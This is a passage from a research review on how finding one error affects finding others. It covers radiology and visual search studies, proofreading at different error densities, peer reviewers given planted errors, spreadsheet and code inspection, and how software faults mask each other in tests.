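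The other laboratory had tried to solve the problem by comparing each two-target display with single-target displays that had the same layout. This reduced the estimate only to 1.50. Becker and colleagues showed that this was because the layout poorly predicted which target people would find first, so matching layouts did not equalize difficulty. Some radiology studies have the same weakness. In one of Berbaum's, the effect was not significant across all cases, but became significant when the researchers kept only the 85% in which readers had reported the other abnormality.

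A simpler test counts every hard target in the two-target images, regardless of the order in which people found the targets. It is also more relevant to checking documents, where what matters is how other errors affect recall, whether or not the checker notices them first. The Hollingworth results show a drop both on this test and after Becker's correction. The table shows them alongside a letter-search experiment from *Grabbing Your Attention* (Adamo, 2016), a dissertation on the causes of these misses.

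| Searchers | Trials counted | Rate for comparison | Hard target beside an easy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 members of a university (Adamo) | Easy target found first | 85.1% (alone) | 69.5% |
| 60 novices (Hollingworth and colleagues) | All | 58.3% (alone) | 48.1% |
| 60 novices (Hollingworth and colleagues) | Easy target found first | 55.4% (corrected) | 46.2% |
| 18 radiologists (Hollingworth and colleagues) | All | 68.5% (alone) | 50.0% |
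| 18 radiologists (Hollingworth and colleagues) | Easy target found first | 66.3% (corrected) | 47.4% |

Selection inflates the 15.6-point difference in the first row by an unknown amount. The measured effect also depends on the baseline, which is how often people find a single target. In *Great expectations*, an experiment on how instructions affect search, two groups found both targets about equally often (56% and 53%), but the measured effect differed because each group's success on second targets was compared with its own success on single ones.

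### Do searchers stop too soon?

The early evidence was against Tuddenham's explanation. In 1991 Berbaum and colleagues found that radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, yet missed more. Later eye-tracking experiments showed that people rarely stop searching as soon as they find the first target. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, an overview of the field, treats the early-stopping explanation as refuted.

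But total time includes the time spent examining and reporting the first target. A 2013 study by Berbaum and colleagues separated that time from the time spent searching the rest of the image by using chest scans made up of many slices. When a scan contained an added nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that showed it and 12 seconds less on the rest, so the total hardly changed.

Hollingworth and colleagues subtracted the time participants spent reporting faces from their search times. When participants missed a hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only one, but 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy face in the same scene. Participants who usually searched longer after finding an easy face found more of the hard ones (a correlation of 0.54) and showed less interference (a correlation of −0.32).

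These results make early stopping a likely cause of some misses, but the second correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people. The researchers also did not make anyone search longer to see whether interference disappeared. Their task gave people good reasons to stop, since the hard faces were well hidden and participants had an average of 30 seconds per scene. However, novices used only about 19 of those seconds, so running out of time probably doesn't explain most of their misses.

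Stopping early can be reasonable if a second target is unlikely, as it is for a proofreader who expects to find few more errors. Several experiments support this account. Fleck and colleagues found that the effect depended on time pressure, rewards and how many targets people expected. In *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2023) showed scenes with two faces often to one group and rarely to another, and found greater interference when these scenes were rare.

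Expectations also affect where people look. Hartzell (2017), in *Expectations Influence Visual Search*, taught 36 students that a circle or a square shown before each display predicted the number and colors of the targets. When the shape and the first target made a second target unlikely, students searched for less time, missed it more often and looked less at items in unexpected colors.

### Similar targets, attention and memory

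Another explanation, called perceptual set, is that finding a target prepares people to look for more of the same kind. After finding a fracture, for example, a radiologist might look for other fractures and miss a tumor. Biggs and colleagues tested this in 2015 with simulated baggage X-rays containing nearly 100 kinds of forbidden item. People missed fewer second items when the two were the same color or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets, and fewest when they were identical. But finding the first item still made people more likely to miss an identical second one, so perceptual set cannot be the whole explanation. Fleck and colleagues also found this effect with two equally pale Ts, and in a later experiment, whether the two Ts pointed the same way made no difference.

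A third explanation is that the found target takes up attention or working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Cain and Mitroff tested this in 2013 by removing the first target from the screen as soon as people found it. People missed fewer second targets than when the first target stayed. In a related experiment, the search ended when people found the first target, and the same display returned several trials later without it. People then found the remaining target as often as they found a target that had been alone from the start.

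This fits the memory explanation, but it is also consistent with early stopping, since people have a new reason to look when the display returns without its first target. Adamo's letter-search experiment provides more specific evidence. It used an eye tracker to record when people looked at each T. They were less likely to recognize the pale T if they looked at it between 135 and 405 milliseconds after looking away from the dark one than if they looked at it about a second after. Psychologists call this kind of brief lapse an attentional blink, and had previously studied it mainly with items flashed one after another in the same place. The experiment compared different delays within two-target trials, so this result does not depend on the single-target baseline that Becker and colleagues criticized.

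Two further results from Adamo's dissertation suggest that attention is involved. Clutter around a target made little difference when the target was alone, but it made a second target harder to detect. People who performed worse on a separate test of sustained attention missed more second targets.

Adamo and colleagues have proposed a theory that combines these causes. In their account, the searcher keeps an image of the first target in working memory, where it directs attention to similar items and leaves less capacity for recognizing others. The image's influence fades with time, so people who search longer do better. Adamo and colleagues describe the theory as largely untested. It also does little to account for people who decide that a second target is unlikely, and the newer experiments suggest that this decision is important.

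### Where searchers looked

Researchers use eye tracking to divide misses into three kinds. In a sampling error, the searcher never looks at the target. In a recognition error, the searcher looks at the target too briefly to recognize it. In a decision error, the searcher looks at the target long enough to recognize it but rejects it.

In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Recognition errors were 20% more common with several abnormalities than with one. In a letter-search experiment, by contrast, Adamo reports that people had never looked at 55.2% of the second targets they missed. In about 20% of the misses, they had looked at the second target after finding the first but hadn't recognized it. The 2021 review describes the split between these two kinds of miss as roughly half and half. The difference from the X-ray study may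 be partly because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, while the letters could be anywhere.

The boundary between recognition and decision errors is uncertain. Researchers usually draw it at a fixed viewing time, often about one second, although some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. Berbaum and colleagues asked radiologists to describe their thoughts aloud and found that fewer misses were conscious rejections than viewing times had suggested.

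Stopping the search early can explain why people never look at a target, but it is a poor explanation for why they miss one they have looked at. The cause may therefore vary with the task. Early stopping may matter more when targets could be anywhere, and failures of recognition may matter more when targets are hard to tell from their surroundings.

### Fewer detections or fewer reports

A radiologist who has found one abnormality may fail to notice a second, or may notice it but be less willing to report it. False alarms help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a radiologist reports 70% of real abnormalities and raises a false alarm on 20% of healthy images. If those figures fall to 60% and 13%, the radiologist has become more cautious but, according to the standard statistical model, still distinguishes sick from healthy about as well as before. If the first figure falls to 60% while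 the false-alarm rate stays at 20%, the radiologist's ability to detect abnormalities has fallen.

Adamo and colleagues report that in the early studies, which used X-ray film, readers found fewer abnormalities but did not raise fewer false alarms. In later studies with digital chest X-rays, including one by Berbaum and colleagues in 2015, both tended to fall. Nobody has explained the change, and viewing time doesn't seem to account for it. The later results suggest that part of the effect is reluctance to report. Asking readers to include doubtful findings might reduce that reluctance, but with more false alarms.

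Most laboratory studies have measured only detections. Hollingworth and colleagues also counted false alarms, and novices clicked on places without a face in 4.6% of one-face scenes and 3.2% of two-face scenes. The difference is consistent with greater caution, but it is small and could also result from shorter searches.

The effect is not equally strong in every study. Besides Becker's two null results, Berbaum and colleagues concluded in 2012 that a serious skeletal injury may not cause readers to miss subtle fractures. Training may also reduce the effect. In an experiment with computer-generated breast scans that contained up to two masses, radiologists and trainees had a subsequent search miss rate of 14.2%, compared with 30.7% for undergraduates. The gap may be partly because experts miss fewer masses of any kind. Training may also help only with familiar images, since the radiologists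 who looked for faces in forests missed many more hard faces when an easy one was present.

### When targets are rare

People also miss more targets when they seldom find one, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in 100 did. People who seldom find anything answer "no target" sooner. In a later experiment with simple displays, people who could correct their last answer often did so, which suggests that they had noticed the target but responded too quickly.

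People also miss more targets of a particular kind when that kind is rare. *How did I miss that?* describes experiments in which people searched both for specific pictures they had memorized and for anything in a category, such as animals. When category targets appeared on only 10% of trials, people missed 36.6% of them and 3.6% of the specific pictures. When both types were equally common, they missed 23% and 9%, respectively. Surprisingly, when a display contained two category targets, finding one seemed to help people find the other, even if it belonged to a different category, which is the opposite of a subsequent search miss.

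For someone checking documents, the two effects could partly cancel out. If only one council report in 100 has an error, the low-prevalence effect predicts that a reader will often miss it. If most reports have several errors, the reader should search each one more thoroughly, but finding the first error might still make the next harder to find. An experiment that gave one group nearly clean reports and another group reports with several errors would mix the two effects. Hollingworth and colleagues avoided this by showing every participant scenes with no faces, one face and two faces in random order.

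The proportion of displays with two targets still affects the size of the effect. Only 12 of the 60 scenes in the 2026 experiment had two faces, so participants had reason to stop after finding one. In Adamo's letter search, 80% of the displays had two targets, and people still seemed to miss more of the hard targets, though how trials were selected explains some of the difference.

### Remedies and second searches

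Tuddenham recommended that radiologists scan an image in a fixed order, and researchers have since tried several other remedies. According to Hartzell, checklists, a minimum search time and directing readers to unexamined areas did not significantly reduce misses. Hartzell also counts removing the first target as a failure, but Adamo and colleagues say the same experiment showed fewer misses. Software that marks suspicious areas made no difference in one study. Injected dyes, which make some areas of an X-ray stand out, made the problem worse, perhaps by drawing attention away from other areas.

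Thinking aloud has worked better. Radiologists who described what they were doing as they read chest X-rays made fewer of these misses, which the researchers had not expected. The radiologists may have searched more deliberately, but nobody knows why it helped. Checklists have worked in a different kind of search, a version of the category task with at most one target per display. People who had to confirm whether each possible target was present missed fewer category targets but took much longer.

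A second search helps little if people miss the same targets again. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, tested whether they do by showing people the same displays twice, mixed in with others. The 34 people in the analysis missed 22% of Ts that stood apart from other letters and 31% of Ts in crowded groups.

People would miss about 5% of the separate Ts in both searches (0.22 × 0.22) if the first kind of miss were completely random, and 22% if the display completely determined it. The results for separate Ts were about a fifth of the way from the random figure to the determined one, and those for crowded Ts were about three tenths of the way between the corresponding figures. This implies that people missed roughly 8% of the separate Ts and 16% of the crowded ones in both searches, so a second search would find about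 half or more of what the first had missed.

*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports a similar experiment in which 22 people saw displays with up to two target Ts instead of one. When both Ts were easy to see, people missed at least one on both occasions in 4.8% of displays, about what random misses would produce. This rose to 17.8% when one T was easy to see and the other was pale. Repeating the search is therefore much less useful for hard targets, as the probability models of proofreading also predict.

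Removing the first target before searching again may be more effective, because it eliminated the interference in the experiment where displays reappeared later. The closest equivalent for a document would be to correct the errors already found and then reread a clean copy.

### From pictures to documents

The evidence on stopping and expectations is the most likely to apply to people reading a document, because they also have to decide when to stop, often under time pressure and with some expectation of how many errors there are. A lapse of attention lasting less than half a second probably matters less to someone who spends ten minutes on a page. Readers also follow the lines in order, so they should leave fewer places unexamined than people searching a picture, unless they skim or give up. Looking at every line won't by itself prevent misses, since radiologists looked at most of the abnormalities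 they failed to report.

The targets also differ. A T is visible in one place, and anyone who looks at it properly can recognize it. In the swimming-pool report, a reader has to calculate the percentage to see that it is wrong, and compare the text with the table to notice that the running costs disagree. Finding one error might use up the time and memory needed for these checks, but it might also make the reader suspicious enough to start checking the figures. Image experiments cannot show which is more likely.

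Visual search experiments provide little evidence about documents with many errors, because most displays had at most two targets and participants often knew this. A drop of ten percentage points in detection between one target and two does not show what would happen with five. Each error found might make the rest harder to find, or a reader who had found three might expect more and search longer.

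In the Hollingworth experiment, the hard face became harder to find when an easy one was present, but the easy face was no harder to find beside a hard one. If documents work the same way, adding obvious mistakes should mainly make subtle ones harder to find. A colleague who notices the mismatched running costs might then be more likely to overlook the weakness of the survey, but the weak survey would have little effect on whether they notice the costs.

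## People checking texts, manuscripts, spreadsheets and code

Many experiments have measured how much people miss when they check a document, but nearly all gave every reader the same number of errors. These experiments show which errors are hard to find, but not whether an error is harder to find when the document contains others. A proofreading experiment from 1959 varied the number, from about one typing error per page to 24.

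### Proofreading at six error densities

In a master's thesis at the University of New Mexico, *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, Ahr (1959) gave 216 students a 15-page text on the geography of Canada. For the first ten pages, six groups of 36 students each had a different number of errors in every five pages: 6, 9, 15, 30, 60 or 120. Ahr used random numbers to choose the line, the word, the letter and the kind of error. Some words had a missing letter ("yor" for "your"), some had a wrong letter ("wark" for "work"), and some had two neighboring letters swapped. Students marked each error with an X and could go through the text only once.

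Ahr expected recall to rise with density, because researchers had already found this in people who monitor equipment. In one experiment, people watching a simulated radar screen detected 46% of targets when ten appeared per hour and 88% when 40 did. In another, people checking dials caught about 81% of the wrong settings when fewer than 2% of settings were wrong, and 95% to 97% when at least 13% were.

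The table gives the results for the first ten pages. The last two columns are calculated from Ahr's totals.

| Errors per five pages | Recall, pages 1–5 | Recall, pages 6–10 | Recall, all ten pages | False alarms per student | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 69% | 73% | 71% | 5.0 | 63% |
| 9 | 66% | 80% | 73% | 3.7 | 78% |
| 15 | 87% | 70% | 78% | 3.4 | 87% |
| 30 | 84% | 88% | 86% | 6.4 | 89% |
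| 60 | 86% | 85% | 85% | 4.8 | 95% |
| 120 | 81% | 77% | 79% | 5.2 | 97% |

The share of errors that students found rose from 71% at the lowest density to 86% with 30 errors per five pages, then fell to 79% with 120. According to Ahr's statistical tests, chance differences between students were very unlikely to explain the pattern. Students still missed far more errors in total at the highest density (about 50 out of 240) than at the lowest (3.5 out of 12).

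The number of false alarms didn't rise or fall steadily as errors increased. The group with 60 errors per five pages found a larger share of its errors than the group with six, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. A greater willingness to mark doubtful words therefore doesn't explain the higher recall. Precision, the share of marked words that were real errors, rose from 63% to 97% mainly because the copies with more errors contained more real errors to find.

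Ahr attributed the rise in recall to expectation, since readers who find few errors come to expect few and are then less ready to notice one. Ahr suggested that recall dropped at the highest density because attention lapses briefly after each find, which would matter more when errors are close together. This would be a form of interference, similar to a subsequent search miss. Ahr cited an experiment in which people watching a clock hand for irregular jumps were more likely to miss a jump within a minute of the last one than after a gap of five to ten minutes. But Ahr also thought that copies with more errors took longer to read, so tiredness could have caused the drop. Reading times were not recorded.

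A more serious problem is that the six groups did not have the same errors. Ahr placed the errors separately for each density, so a group could have low recall because its errors happened to be hard. This could easily happen when five pages contained only six or nine errors. In the group with 15, recall fell from 87% in the first five pages to 70% in the next five, although the density was the same. That drop is larger than the difference between the best and worst densities over all ten pages. Ahr's tests allowed for differences between students but not between errors.

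### When the density changed

For the last five pages, Ahr divided each group into three and gave the subgroups 6, 30 or 120 errors, regardless of how many the group had had before. If readers carry their expectations with them, students used to finding many errors should find a larger share in these pages than students used to finding few. They did slightly better, as those who had previously had 30 or more errors per five pages found 79% and those who had had 15 or fewer found 74%. Ahr's test compared all six groups and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so Ahr concluded that the experiment showed no carry-over. A test for a steady rise in the share found as the earlier number of errors increased might have reached significance.

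The effect of current density also became weaker. In the last five pages, students found 75% of the errors when there were six, 74% when there were 30 and 80% when there were 120, and these differences were not significant either. Students with 30 errors per five pages had the highest recall in the first ten pages, at 86%, but that density now produced the lowest. The twelve students who had 30 errors per five pages throughout found only 71% in the last five.

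The peak at 30 errors is therefore doubtful. The comparison between the extremes is more consistent, because recall was higher with 120 errors than with six in all three parts of the text (81% against 69%, 77% against 73%, and 80% against 75%). If each error had made the others much harder to find, recall should have been lower with 20 times as many. Ahr's results are evidence against strong interference between typing errors, unless the copies with fewer errors happened to have harder ones in all three parts.

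### Errors in a word and errors in a sentence

A reader can usually spot a typing error from a single word, but most of the faults in the swimming-pool report need more context. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015) compared errors that need different amounts of context. The experiment used four passages of about 350 words, each with eight misspellings, eight errors of grammar or punctuation, and eight errors of meaning. One error of meaning was the word "never" in a sentence about why ice moves down a mountain, so that the snow never built up.

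The participants, 24 young adults and 24 older ones, had to find and correct the errors in two of the passages. They corrected 76% of the misspellings, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors of meaning. In the other two passages, every error was in bold italics, so participants only had to correct it. Overall, they corrected 83% of the errors in these passages, compared with 59% in the others, which suggests that finding the errors was a large part of the difficulty.

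Shafto's explanation is that a fluent reader recognizes a misspelled word more or less automatically. In an error of meaning, each word is correct in itself, so the reader must combine several words or sentences to see that they don't fit, which takes attention. Shafto cites earlier research in which background noise made people worse at finding errors that need context, but not at finding misspellings. The explanation also fits Shafto's own experiment, in which older adults were about as good as young ones at finding misspellings but worse at finding errors of grammar and meaning.

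A Danish experiment found misspellings the hardest errors to notice. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, gave 211 high-school students two texts that together contained about 1,500 words and 100 errors. The students had to skim for meaning, underline any errors they noticed and avoid going back. They found 54% of the errors overall, but only 33% of the misspellings.

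The two experiments used different kinds of misspelling. Shafto's included swapped letters, as in "suonds" for "sounds", which look wrong at a glance. The Danish misspellings were common mistakes, and most sounded like the correct word, such as *virklig* for *virkelig* ("really"). Students noticed 68% of wrong verb forms that sounded different from the correct form, but only 50% of those that sounded the same.

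Søby and colleagues also found that students tended to overlook the kinds of grammar error that are common in students' own essays. Familiarity may make these errors less surprising, but common errors also often sound right, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

Lack of knowledge explains few of the missed grammar errors. The students scored an average of 16.8 out of 17 on a short grammar quiz after the reading, but even the best reader found only 92 of the 100 errors in the texts, and the worst found one.

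People can miss a misspelling more easily when the context makes the word predictable. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, Harris and Perfetti (2016) planted 60 errors in a 14-page biography of Al Gore. In their first experiment, 71 students had to find the errors and understand the text. They found about 80% of misspellings in words that were easy to guess from the sentence, such as "system" after "solar", and 86% in words that were hard to guess. This is probably because people identify a predictable word quickly and look at it less carefully.

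| Experiment | Kind of error | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ahr | Wrong letter | 88% |
| Ahr | Swapped letters | 80% |
| Ahr | Missing letter | 74% |
| Shafto | Misspelling | 76% |
| Shafto | Grammar or punctuation | 63% |
| Shafto | Meaning | 39% |
| Søby and colleagues | Word order | 71% |
| Søby and colleagues | Verb form | 59% |
| Søby and colleagues | Agreement with a noun | 55% |
| Søby and colleagues | Misspelling | 33% |
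| Harris and Perfetti | Misspelling | 83% |
| Harris and Perfetti | Omitted word | 52% |
| Harris and Perfetti | Repeated word | 48% |

In the biography, recall differed by 35 percentage points between misspellings and repeated words, although the same people were reading the same pages. Recall differed by at most 15 points between Ahr's error densities over the first ten pages. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of density by comparing a study that planted many errors with one that planted few, because the kind of error can easily matter more.

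The reader's purpose also affects how many errors they notice. Harris and Perfetti gave the same biography to other students as a comprehension test, with only a note at the bottom of the instructions asking them to circle any errors they noticed. Students who circled any errors found, on average, 71% of the misspellings, 34% of the omitted words and 31% of the repeated words. Harris and Perfetti suggest that a shorter text with the same errors would have made readers more attentive, but they did not test this.

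Ahr's experiment did not include errors of meaning, where interference seems most likely. Spelling mistakes might draw a reader's attention to individual letters and away from the argument, so the reader overlooks a contradiction between two paragraphs. Testing this would require putting the same contradiction into a copy with no typing errors and a copy full of them.

### Peer reviewers and planted errors

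Reviewers of scientific papers look for errors that take a lot of context to detect, such as a method that cannot support the conclusion. In 1998 Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of a journal of emergency medicine a manuscript about a fictitious drug trial, with ten major and 13 minor errors planted in it. About 200 reviewers replied, and on average they reported about a third of the major errors. Two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

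In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish. According to a summary by HowStuffWorks, they sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Half of these found two errors or fewer, and 16% found none. *The Peer Review Process*, a 2024 literature review, notes that nobody found more than five.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers each. Every paper had nine major and five minor errors in its methods. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which is 29% to 33% of the nine.

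Reviewers varied widely around these averages. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers, reports that reviewers caught an average of 2.58 errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The standard deviation would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error, independently of the other errors. Some reviewers therefore caught a disproportionate share. They may have been more skilled or more thorough, or the others may have stopped earlier.

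### Do reviewers stop once they have reason to reject?

At least one reviewer of the BMJ paper with eight errors stopped early. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, later described the experience in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. Greenhalgh had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller review, which the editors never requested. Greenhalgh was sure that many other reviewers would have done the same.

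A reviewer who lists three of eight errors has a recall of 38%, even if they noticed more. Stopping at three makes sense if the review is meant to advise an editor, because a fourth fatal flaw would not change the decision. But authors who use the review to correct the paper may fix the three listed flaws and leave the rest.

Reviewers who rejected a paper listed more errors than the others, which suggests that this kind of stopping does not explain most of the low scores. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions reported 30%, and those who recommended acceptance reported 17%. Schroter and colleagues also found that reviewers who did not reject the papers detected fewer errors. In all three papers, reviewers most often detected a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than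 60% of those who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

This does not rule out early stopping, because finding more errors is itself a reason to reject, and reviewers who rejected a paper may have noticed even more than they listed. But the reviewers who recommended acceptance reported the fewest errors, and they had not stopped because of a fatal flaw. Early stopping may lower some reviewers' scores, but many serious errors seem to have gone unnoticed. An editor could measure the effect of early stopping by asking everyone who rejects a paper to go back and complete their list of errors.

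Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Both kinds of training made only a small difference to the number of errors found. A Cochrane review of ten studies similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

None of these three experiments varied the number of planted errors. If one did, recall could fall sharply as the number of errors rose, simply because reviewers stopped early. A reviewer who always lists three flaws finds a smaller share of them in a paper with more, even if the errors are not distracting at all.

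### Spreadsheets, alone and in groups

Spreadsheet errors can be hard to see because a cell normally displays only the result of its formula. In an experiment from the 1990s, Galletta and colleagues gave 113 business students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. The students found about half, and those who checked it on paper did better than those who used a screen.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), sixty students inspected a spreadsheet with planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups.

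The improvement is large, but smaller than it would be if people missed errors independently. In that case, three people who each have a 63% chance of finding any given error should together find 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³). The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some errors were hard for everyone, as in the proofreading models that have easy and hard errors. A group can also lose a correct finding if the other members persuade the person who made it that nothing is wrong.

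Some of the gain may have come from the students taking another look at the same spreadsheet, rather than from working together. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with students who inspected it alone twice. Since everyone received the same errors, the experiment does not show whether groups are more useful when a spreadsheet has many errors than when it has few.

### Code inspection and reading speed

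Programmers also find errors by reading code, and reading speed affects how many they find. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed records from a training course in which programmers reviewed their own work. They concluded that 200 lines an hour or fewer was an effective rate. Programmers reviewing at that rate found more than half of the defects in their code.

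When time is limited, errors can make each other harder to catch because writing up each one leaves less time for reading. Suppose a reviewer has an hour to check 200 lines of code and needs three minutes to write up each defect. With two defects to report, the reviewer has 54 minutes to read and must cover about 220 lines an hour. With ten, only 30 minutes remain, and the speed rises to 400 lines an hour. At the faster speed, the reviewer could miss a larger share of the defects, even if noticing one had no direct effect on noticing another.

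The same problem could arise with any document that people check against a deadline. Without a deadline, a reader can spend longer on a document that turns out to have many errors. Studies of density should therefore record reading time and reporting time separately, as some of the later X-ray experiments did. Ahr recorded neither, but marking a word with an X is so quick that most students probably still had enough time to read.

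### Seeing someone else's comment first

Programmers reviewing code can often see earlier reviewers' comments on the same code. These comments could suggest what to look for, or they could distract from other problems. Spadini and colleagues (2020) tested both possibilities in *Primers or Reminders?* by having 85 developers review a code change. Some of the developers could see a comment that pointed out one of the bugs.

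Developers who saw the comment were more likely to find another bug of the same type, but only when it was a type that reviewers don't normally consider. The experiment found no sign that the comment made them less likely to find bugs of other types.

In visual search experiments, finding a target also helped people notice similar ones, but it made them more likely to miss others. The developers showed no such drawback, perhaps because they were given a description of the first bug instead of finding it themselves. It therefore took less of their time and attention, and gave them no reason to feel that they had done their job. A sample of 85 is also too small to rule out a modest distracting effect.

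The result suggests that a colleague who marks an unusual kind of error in a council report may help the next reader find others like it. If the first reader notes that the report dates the roof repair before the choice of builder, the second may check the other dates. Readers who plan to use Pólya's formula should still work separately.

### Checking one's own writing

Writers often say they cannot see their own mistakes. A common explanation is that they read what they meant to write instead of what is on the page. This is plausible because people overlook more misspellings in predictable words, and a writer's own text is among the most predictable they can read.

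The direct evidence on familiar texts is weaker, and Harris and Perfetti describe the earlier experiments as contradictory. In some, reading a passage beforehand made people faster and more accurate at proofreading it, but in another it made them worse. How people became familiar with the text may matter. In further experiments, people noticed more misspellings in a passage after typing it, which makes people attend to the letters. They did not notice more after using its information to write their own essay, which makes people attend to the meaning.

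*Revisiting the Self-Generation Effect in Proofreading* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2022) used an eye tracker to compare how people proofread their own writing and other people's. The first experiment found no disadvantage for people's own texts. In the second, participants also studied what they had written, to make it unusually familiar. They did slightly worse on their own texts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Any disadvantage in these conditions was too small for the experiments to establish.

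The kind of error and people's effort mattered more. Participants missed more wrong words than misspellings, and those who spent longer proofreading and looked at more of the text found more errors.

Another reader can still find errors that the writer cannot, because some errors come from the writer's mistaken beliefs. In the Danish experiment, students who did better on a spelling test also noticed more misspellings. A student who thinks *virklig* is correct will not mark it in anyone's essay, and the council officer who believes the pool opened in 1974 could reread that sentence many times without seeing a problem.

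## Tests, compilers and proof checkers when defects interact

A program that checks other programs can miss one defect because of another, even though it doesn't get tired or stop looking because it has already found something. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct answer, so it detects a fault (the usual name for a defect in a program) only if the fault changes that output. A second fault masks the first when it prevents or hides that change.

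### Two faults in a five-line program

Suppose the council uses this program to summarize attendance at the swimming pool:

```
visits = read_file("visits.txt")
average = sum(visits) / 12
print(average)
if average < 900:
    print("Attendance is low")
```

The file for the test has 1,000 visits in each month, so the program should print 1,000 and no warning.

First, suppose the programmer has misspelled the name of the file and has also typed 11 instead of 12. The program crashes on the first line, so the test fails and the division never runs. If the programmer corrects the file name but doesn't run the test again, the second fault remains. Another run would reveal it, because the program would print 1,091.

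Suppose the file name is right, but the program leaves December out of the sum and also divides by 11. Either fault alone would give a wrong average, but together they give 11,000/11, or 1,000, and the test passes. A test with uneven months would catch them. With 400 visits in December and 1,000 in every other month, the correct average would be 950, but the program would still print 1,000.

One fault can also make another visible. Suppose the program leaves out December and the programmer typed 950 instead of 900 in the warning line. If the test checks only whether the warning appears, neither fault alone makes the test fail. With both, the average of 917 is below 950, so the program prints a false warning. Correcting either fault makes the test pass again, so the programmer may never find the other.

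| Faults in the program | Average printed | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | No |
| December left out | 917 | No |
| Divides by 11 | 1,091 | No |
| December left out, divides by 11 | 1,000 | No |
| Warns below 950 | 1,000 | No |
| December left out, warns below 950 | 917 | Yes |

### How often faults hide each other

The two-copy design is easy to use with programs, because researchers can run the same tests on both copies. Debroy and Wong (2009) used it in *Insights on Fault Interference for Programs with Multiple Bugs*, with a standard collection of small programs called the Siemens suite. Some tests that failed with one fault passed after the researchers added another, an effect called masking. Other tests failed only when both faults were present. Masking was more common, though not under all conditions. In *Fault Interaction and Its Repercussions*, DiGiuseppe and Jones (2011)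 studied more than 65,000 versions of six programs and identified four kinds of interaction. The most common was also one fault obscuring another.

A failed test does not show where the fault is. Some debugging tools estimate the location by recording which lines run during each test and ranking the lines that run mostly in failed tests as the most suspicious. In another 2011 study, DiGiuseppe and Jones tried this method on more than 13,000 versions of three programs, each version containing several faults. Extra faults made little difference to how well the method located at least one fault, and often helped. But the rank of a particular fault could change greatly when others were present.

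When a program has more faults, a tool is more likely to find at least one, because some may be easy to locate, but it can still get worse at finding the rest. Suppose one fault causes 95 of 100 failed tests and another causes five. The lines containing the second fault may run in few of the failures, so the tool ranks them low. Once the programmer repairs the first fault, the second causes every remaining failure, and its lines should rise toward the top of the ranking. *Debugging the Undebuggable*, a 2025 conference paper, describes programs with several faults as still difficult for debugging and repair tools. Researchers have also tested language models on such programs.

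### Masking in combinations of settings

Many faults appear only when two settings occur together. Testers therefore choose a small set of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once. Suppose a swimming pool's booking system serves adults and children, accepts cards and vouchers, and works on phones and computers. Four tests include every pair: an adult paying by card on a phone, an adult paying by voucher on a computer, a child paying by card on a computer, and a child paying by voucher on a phone.

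If the system crashes whenever a child uses a voucher, the fourth test (a child using a voucher on a phone) ends before it checks anything about phones. No other test combines a child with a phone, or a voucher with a phone. The test plan lists both pairs as covered, but a fault in either would go unnoticed. The tester can fix the crash and rerun the test. If the fix has to wait, two extra tests (a child paying by card on a phone and an adult using a voucher on a phone) cover the missing pairs.

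### The coupling hypothesis

If faults often cancelled each other, testers would have to design tests for combinations of faults, which would be impractical because a program with 1,000 possible faults has 499,500 possible pairs. In 1978, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed the coupling hypothesis, which is that tests able to catch all the simple faults will also catch most combinations of them. Offutt (1992) tested it in *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect* and found that tests designed to catch single small changes to a program also caught more than 99% of double and triple changes.

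This is probably because a set of tests misses two faults only if they cancel out in every test. The pool program's two wrong numbers cancel out when all months are equal, but not when December is quieter than the rest. However, the theory behind the hypothesis doesn't cover every way faults can interact.

The hypothesis also concerns only whether at least one test fails. A single failed test is enough to catch a combination of faults, even if one fault has prevented the other from running. The hypothesis is therefore good evidence that tests will reject a program with several faults, but not that they will reveal each fault.

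### Why compilers miss errors and invent others

A compiler translates a program into a form that a computer can run, and reports errors it finds. It usually checks grammar first, then whether names and data types are used correctly. A missing bracket can therefore stop the compiler before it reaches a misspelled name further down.

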